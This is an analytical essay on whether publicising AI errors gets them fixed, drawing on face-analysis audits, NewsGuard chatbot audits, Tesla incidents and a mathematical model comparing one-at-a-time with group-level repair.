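Suppose a researcher finds 200 false statements that a chatbot makes about small businesses. The researcher picks 100 at random, gets them into the news and keeps quiet about the rest. Three months later, the researcher asks all 200 questions again. If the chatbot then answers 70 of the publicised questions correctly and 50 of the others, the estimated effect of publicity is 20 percentage points, give or take about 13.

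The random choice matters because journalists prefer errors that are striking and easy to reproduce, and those may also be the easiest to repair. Publicising the second hundred right after the retest would limit the harm from withholding them.

Even this design can miss a real effect. If the developer reads the news stories and repairs the whole class of errors, both halves might improve to 90%, leaving no difference between them. The researcher would also need to track similar errors at a developer that the stories didn't mention.

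No controlled study appears to have compared publicised and unpublicised errors in language models. Full Fact's trial had no unchecked claims to compare with the checked ones. The closest precedent is an older comparison of face-analysis products.

### The Gender Shades audits

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify a face as male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament, fairly evenly balanced between men and women and between darker and lighter skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results without company names in December 2017, and published the study, *Gender Shades*, with the names in February 2018.

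For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The three companies that it had named had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program misclassified 31.37% of these women and Kairos's 22.50%. The table also gives the gap between each program's error rates on its worst and best groups.

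| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |

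These companies were not assigned at random to be named or unnamed. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen well-known products with a large market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because the company had engaged publicly with the first audit. The publicity had therefore reached Kairos too, which may have narrowed the difference between the two groups. Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less money for repairs.

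The lack of 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos is a more serious gap, but arithmetic can partly fill it. To have improved by even 17.7 points, Amazon's program would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, roughly as many as random guessing would. None of the named programs had been nearly that bad, so Amazon had probably improved less than they had. Kairos's error rate would have had to start at about 40%, which is easier to believe. IBM, despite being on the original list, was only about 5.5 points better than Kairos on this group in 2018.

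The audit also gave the companies private notice of the results, more than seven weeks before newspapers had them. When the study naming the companies came out, IBM had figures ready for an improved version. It had evidently started the repair before the public knew of the problem, though it knew that publication was coming.

The kind of error the audit publicised may have mattered as much as the publicity. When a user complained about an offensive label in Google Photos, Google blocked the word "gorilla". Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for whole groups of people, which would not have changed much if the companies had blocked a few photographs. IBM and Microsoft both implied that they had responded with more varied training data, a repair that applies to whole groups. The companies did not have the test photographs, so their better scores probably reflect a real improvement, although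 the published description was detailed enough for them to build a similar test and tune their programs to it.

A company's own announcement of a repair is a poor substitute for an independent retest. IBM tested its repaired program and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence, so its figure left out many of the difficult faces.

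Racial disparities remained in other face-recognition tasks after the improvement. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs, mostly on matching two photographs of the same person. This is a different task from classifying a face as male or female. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft ruled out sales to police until a federal law regulated them. These decisions make it hard to say how long the repairs would have lasted.

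### What is known about language models

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares similar AI incidents that did and did not draw a response. It takes them from a public database that consists almost entirely of English-language media reports, so even the incidents without a response had some publicity. The number of reports attached to an incident can't be used to measure attention either, because volunteers submit only a small fraction of the coverage.

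NewsGuard's audits allow a before-and-after comparison because the company at first published only the chatbots' combined results. NewsGuard argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that individual scores would draw undue attention to the worst chatbot and away from faults that all of them share. Raji and Buolamwini argued nearly the opposite, that naming several competitors at once gives each of them a reason to improve. NewsGuard later moved towards that approach. It offered individual scores from its May 2025 audit to people who work at AI companies, then published individual scores for everyone that September (NewsGuard, 2025).

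The results give little indication of whether naming worked. The combined failure rate, which counts false claims and refusals, was 24% in May 2025, when the audit concentrated on a Russian propaganda network. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts it at 40% in June and 25% in July. It was 35%, all of it false claims, in August, when NewsGuard first published names with the audit. By January 2026 the rate of false claims had fallen to a little over 28%, a drop about half as large as the one between June and July, when no individual scores were public.

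A better test would be whether the chatbots with the worst public scores improved the most. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero in August 2024 to 46% a year later, while Mistral's stayed at 37% and Claude's was the lowest, at 10%. NewsGuard's public summary for January 2026 has no individual scores to compare with these. Even if it did, chance would complicate the comparison. Each chatbot answers 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims, so a score of 46% is about 14 answers and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 64%. A chatbot that does unusually badly in one audit is therefore likely to do better in the next, whether or not anyone names it publicly.

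Because each audit uses new claims, a developer could also fix every error found in one audit and still score badly in the next. The audits measure whether chatbots are getting better at handling false news in general, but not what happened to the publicised errors. NewsGuard could find out by testing chatbots again on claims from its 2025 audits, and also testing them on claims of the same age from its catalogue that it had never used in an audit.

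NPR reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks used as training data may greatly improve a model's answers about the claims they cover. The finding concerns publicity about false claims, and an article about a chatbot's mistake may have a different effect.

Errors in languages with less press coverage might last longer because fewer journalists look for them. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The failure rate was above 50% in Russian and Chinese. But the European Broadcasting Union found problems regardless of language when journalists checked more than 3,000 news answers in 14 languages, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

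The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither followed errors over time. Russian and Chinese are also widely spoken. State control of the media may explain the results in those languages better than a shortage of reporters, since another study described by NPR found that models answered more favourably about China's government in Chinese than in English. A direct test would be to publicise an error in English and then check whether it also disappeared from answers in Spanish or Hindi.

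Comparing private people with public figures is just as hard. Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a private person and the Australian mayor Brian Hood was a public figure, but the news covered both cases. The comparison would need private people whose cases the news didn't cover, and they may not know what a chatbot has told others about them.

### Errors that leave no record

Many users give no sign that an answer has gone wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no clear sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, a clear sign in 12%, and mixed signs in 9%. One common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, is a wrong answer that the model states firmly and the user accepts.

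These figures count replies that misunderstood the request as well as false statements. They also exaggerate how often people overlook errors, because in 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message and so couldn't object in a later one. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations, the share without a sign fell to 50%.

Four newer models also answered 2,000 of the old questions. They failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. That second result was almost inevitable, since no user was there to react to the new answers. Many people probably still miss errors, but this experiment doesn't measure how many.

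*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path from noticing an error to recording it publicly as a funnel. Sudden, dramatic harm has a good chance of being recorded if the victim is a vocal English speaker with money and the link to AI is clear, but slow harm spread over many people is unlikely to be. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

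*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies told investors about them, warns that incident databases have the same bias: they contain too many cases from large English-speaking companies. A researcher can use these databases to find publicised errors but has to look elsewhere for unpublicised ones.

### The fire truck and the school bus

If publicity brings only some errors to a developer's attention, the developer could use each report to look for other errors with the same cause. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*. Most of them work at Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, and their main example comes from driving.

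In 2023 a Tesla was in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck that had its lights on. Chang and colleagues infer that Tesla "likely patched" this scenario, because they know of no later reports of crashes into fire trucks. In 2025 a Tesla failed to stop beside a parked school bus. Chang and colleagues argue that both cases had the same cause, a failure to stop for public service vehicles standing in traffic with people nearby, and that fixing this cause in 2023 would have prevented the later failure.

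The patch is their inference, and a lack of reported crashes is weak evidence for it because crashes into fire trucks are rare in any case. The school-bus incident, which they describe as a potentially fatal crash, was a staged test. According to *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025), the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, ran the test eight times, and the car hit a child-sized dummy every time. That car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), whereas the car in the 2023 crash was using Autopilot, a different Tesla product.

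Tesla had also tried to fix a similar problem before the fatal 2023 crash. Fortune (2021) reported that the company updated Autopilot in September 2021 to recognise parked emergency vehicles better, after its cars had hit first responders' vehicles 12 times. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, then asked why Tesla had not issued a recall. In its letter, NHTSA (2021) said the update improved detection of emergency lights in low light and went to certain models. The car in the 2023 crash may not have received the update. If it did, the update failed on the kind of vehicle it was meant to recognise.

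The Dawn Project had warned Tesla about the school-bus fault two and a half years before the 2025 test and had advertised it during the 2023 Super Bowl, as Jalopnik reported in *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test*. The case is therefore better evidence that a heavily publicised fault can persist. Tesla may have discounted the warning because the group's backer, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to car makers.

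### One-at-a-time and group-level repair

The example is weak, but Chang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a deployed model has *M* hidden errors, each in a different situation. In each round, one of these situations comes up at random. If the model still gets it wrong, the developer tries to repair that error and succeeds with probability *p*ᵣ.

When *s* errors remain, the next round brings up one of them with probability *s*/*M*, and the repair then works with probability *p*ᵣ. The developer therefore waits *M*/(*s* × *p*ᵣ) rounds on average for the next successful repair. Adding up these waits, from *s* = *M* down to *s* = 1, gives

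expected rounds, one at a time = (*M*/*p*ᵣ) × *H*(*M*)

where *H*(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

For group-level repair, the errors fall into *K* equal groups, each with its own cause. When an error comes up, the developer tries to repair its whole group and succeeds with probability *p*ₚ. The same reasoning, with groups in place of errors, gives

expected rounds, by group = (*K*/*p*ₚ) × *H*(*K*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 errors, a single repair works half the time (*p*ᵣ = 0.5) but a group repair works only a tenth of the time (*p*ₚ = 0.1).

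| Method | Errors in each group | Expected rounds to fix everything |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | – | 14,971 |
| 10 groups | 100 | 293 |
| 100 groups | 10 | 5,187 |
| 200 groups | 5 | 11,756 |
| 250 groups | 4 | 15,252 |
| 500 groups | 2 | 33,964 |

With ten large groups, group-level repair is about 50 times faster. With 500 pairs it takes more than twice as long as fixing errors singly, because each success removes only two errors and nine attempts in ten fail. Chang and colleagues give the general condition. Group-level repair needs no more rounds if

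*p*ₚ/*p*ᵣ ≥ (*K* × *H*(*K*)) / (*M* × *H*(*M*))

For ten groups, the right-hand side is about 0.004, so a group repair would break even if it worked only once in 511 attempts. For 500 groups, it is about 0.45, so a group repair would have to work at least 23% of the time to break even.

Fixing errors one at a time is slow mainly at the end. On average, the developer removes the first 500 errors in about 1,385 rounds, but the last one alone takes 2,000, because it comes up only once in a thousand rounds and half of the attempts to fix it fail. Steady early progress can therefore make the remaining work look much smaller than it is.

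The model also describes the backlog, the errors that have come up at least once and that the developer hasn't fixed. With one-at-a-time repair, the expected backlog after *t* rounds is

*M* × [(1 − *p*ᵣ/*M*)ᵗ − (1 − 1/*M*)ᵗ]

The first term counts the errors that remain, and the second subtracts those that have never come up. In the example, the backlog peaks at about 250 errors after nearly 1,400 rounds. With ten groups, it peaks at about 32 after fewer than 100 rounds.

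Chang and colleagues go too far when they write that the backlog under group-level repair is no worse than under one-at-a-time repair even if every error forms its own group. In that case, their formula for group-level repair is the one above with *p*ₚ in place of *p*ᵣ. They assume that group repairs succeed less often, so the backlog is larger. With the same probabilities as before, it would contain 537 errors after 1,000 rounds, compared with 239 under one-at-a-time repair.

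The model assumes that a failed group repair leaves even the reported error in place. This puts group repair at a disadvantage, because a real developer could patch that error and then work on the rest. The model also assumes that no repair damages any other answer. This favours group repair, which changes more of an AI model's behaviour and so has more opportunities to do damage. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, for example, one instruction meant to make an AI model detect hidden requirements mostly made it detect ones that did not exist. The model also counts only rounds, and so leaves out the extra data and testing that a group repair may need, which could be far more than a single repair needs.

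The developer also has to find the groups. Chang and colleagues propose starting from written requirements, such as a driving handbook, and breaking them down into the conditions a system must handle. The developer would then match each reported error to these conditions and look for those where failures cluster. Chang and colleagues list several parts of this process as open problems, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to tell whether a weakness comes from missing data or poor learning.

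For AI search summaries, one condition might be that two businesses have similar names, which led to the confusion over both the Millbank restaurant and the Munich publishers. Google could take thousands of pairs of similarly named businesses from business registers, test whether its summaries mix them up, and train or instruct the system to compare addresses before it attaches news to a business. Herrfort's complaint would then have helped owners who had never heard of her, but not somebody whose summary repeated a joke from Reddit, because that error has a different cause.

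### Unequal attention

Chang and colleagues assume that every error is equally likely to come up, which publicity makes unrealistic. The following extension of their model is original and does not appear in their paper. Let *q* be the probability that a particular error comes to the developer's attention in a given round. The developer then fixes it in that round with probability *q* × *p*ᵣ, so

expected wait for one error = 1/(*q* × *p*ᵣ)

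With *p*ᵣ = 0.5, an error with *q* = 0.1 lasts 20 rounds on average, and one with *q* = 0.0001 lasts 20,000. If a round takes a week, that is about five months for the first error and 385 years for the second. No model stays in use for that long, so the obscure error will remain until the company replaces the model, and perhaps longer.

Such a small *q* is easy to reach. Suppose each of four steps has a one-in-ten chance: someone who would recognise the error sees it that week, that person reports it, the report gets past the first check, and an engineer takes it up. Multiplying the four chances gives a *q* of 0.0001.

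Suppose that the famous error and the obscure one have the same cause, and that the developer repairs them together with *p*ₚ = 0.1. Either error can prompt the repair. If they never come up in the same round, the expected wait is 1/((0.1 + 0.0001) × 0.1), or about 100 rounds.

| Error | *q* | Expected wait, one at a time | Expected wait, as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.1 | 20 rounds | About 100 rounds |
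| Obscure | 0.0001 | 20,000 rounds | About 100 rounds |

The obscure error is fixed much sooner because it shares the attention that the famous one gets. The famous error goes unfixed for five times as long, but the developer can avoid this by patching it at once and continuing to work on the group. Grouping helps much less when none of the errors gets much attention. Ten errors with *q* = 0.0001 each would still go unfixed for about 10,000 rounds.

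The values of *q* here are invented, and real values change over time. An error's *q* may be tiny for years and then jump when a newspaper reports the error.

### Publicity as a signal of harm and reach

There is a good case for letting publicity guide repairs. An error seen by thousands of people is more likely to reach the news than one seen by ten. If *q* rises with the number of readers, the developer will tend to fix the most widely read errors first, without measuring anything. A news story can also supply evidence of harm, as coverage of Google's liver-test summaries did.

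Chang and colleagues accept that some failures need an immediate, targeted fix. They also think repairing reported errors may be enough when the possible errors are few, when they share no causes, or when fixing errors as a group is far harder than fixing them one at a time. User feedback may be the best guide when the goal keeps changing, as it does for a system that writes jokes for social media.

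Publicity indicates an error's reach better than its harm. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that incidents reported in the media tend to be surprising or controversial. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" was funny and easy to check, and it became far better known than most errors about medicines.

Journalists and campaigners could give developers more useful information by publishing error rates for a class of questions, as Gender Shades did for groups of people. A reporter who had tested a hundred questions about liver, kidney and thyroid results would have given Google more to fix than two search phrases, and would have had more to retest afterwards.

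Developers can also look for errors that nobody reports by having another model check a random sample of ordinary conversations, much as Potts and Sudhof did. An error's chance of being sampled depends on how often it occurs, not on who notices it. Potts and Sudhof warn, though, that their labelling model was much more capable than the models it checked, an advantage a developer would lack when monitoring its newest model. The checking model would also need a reliable source about a private person to recognise a false claim about them.
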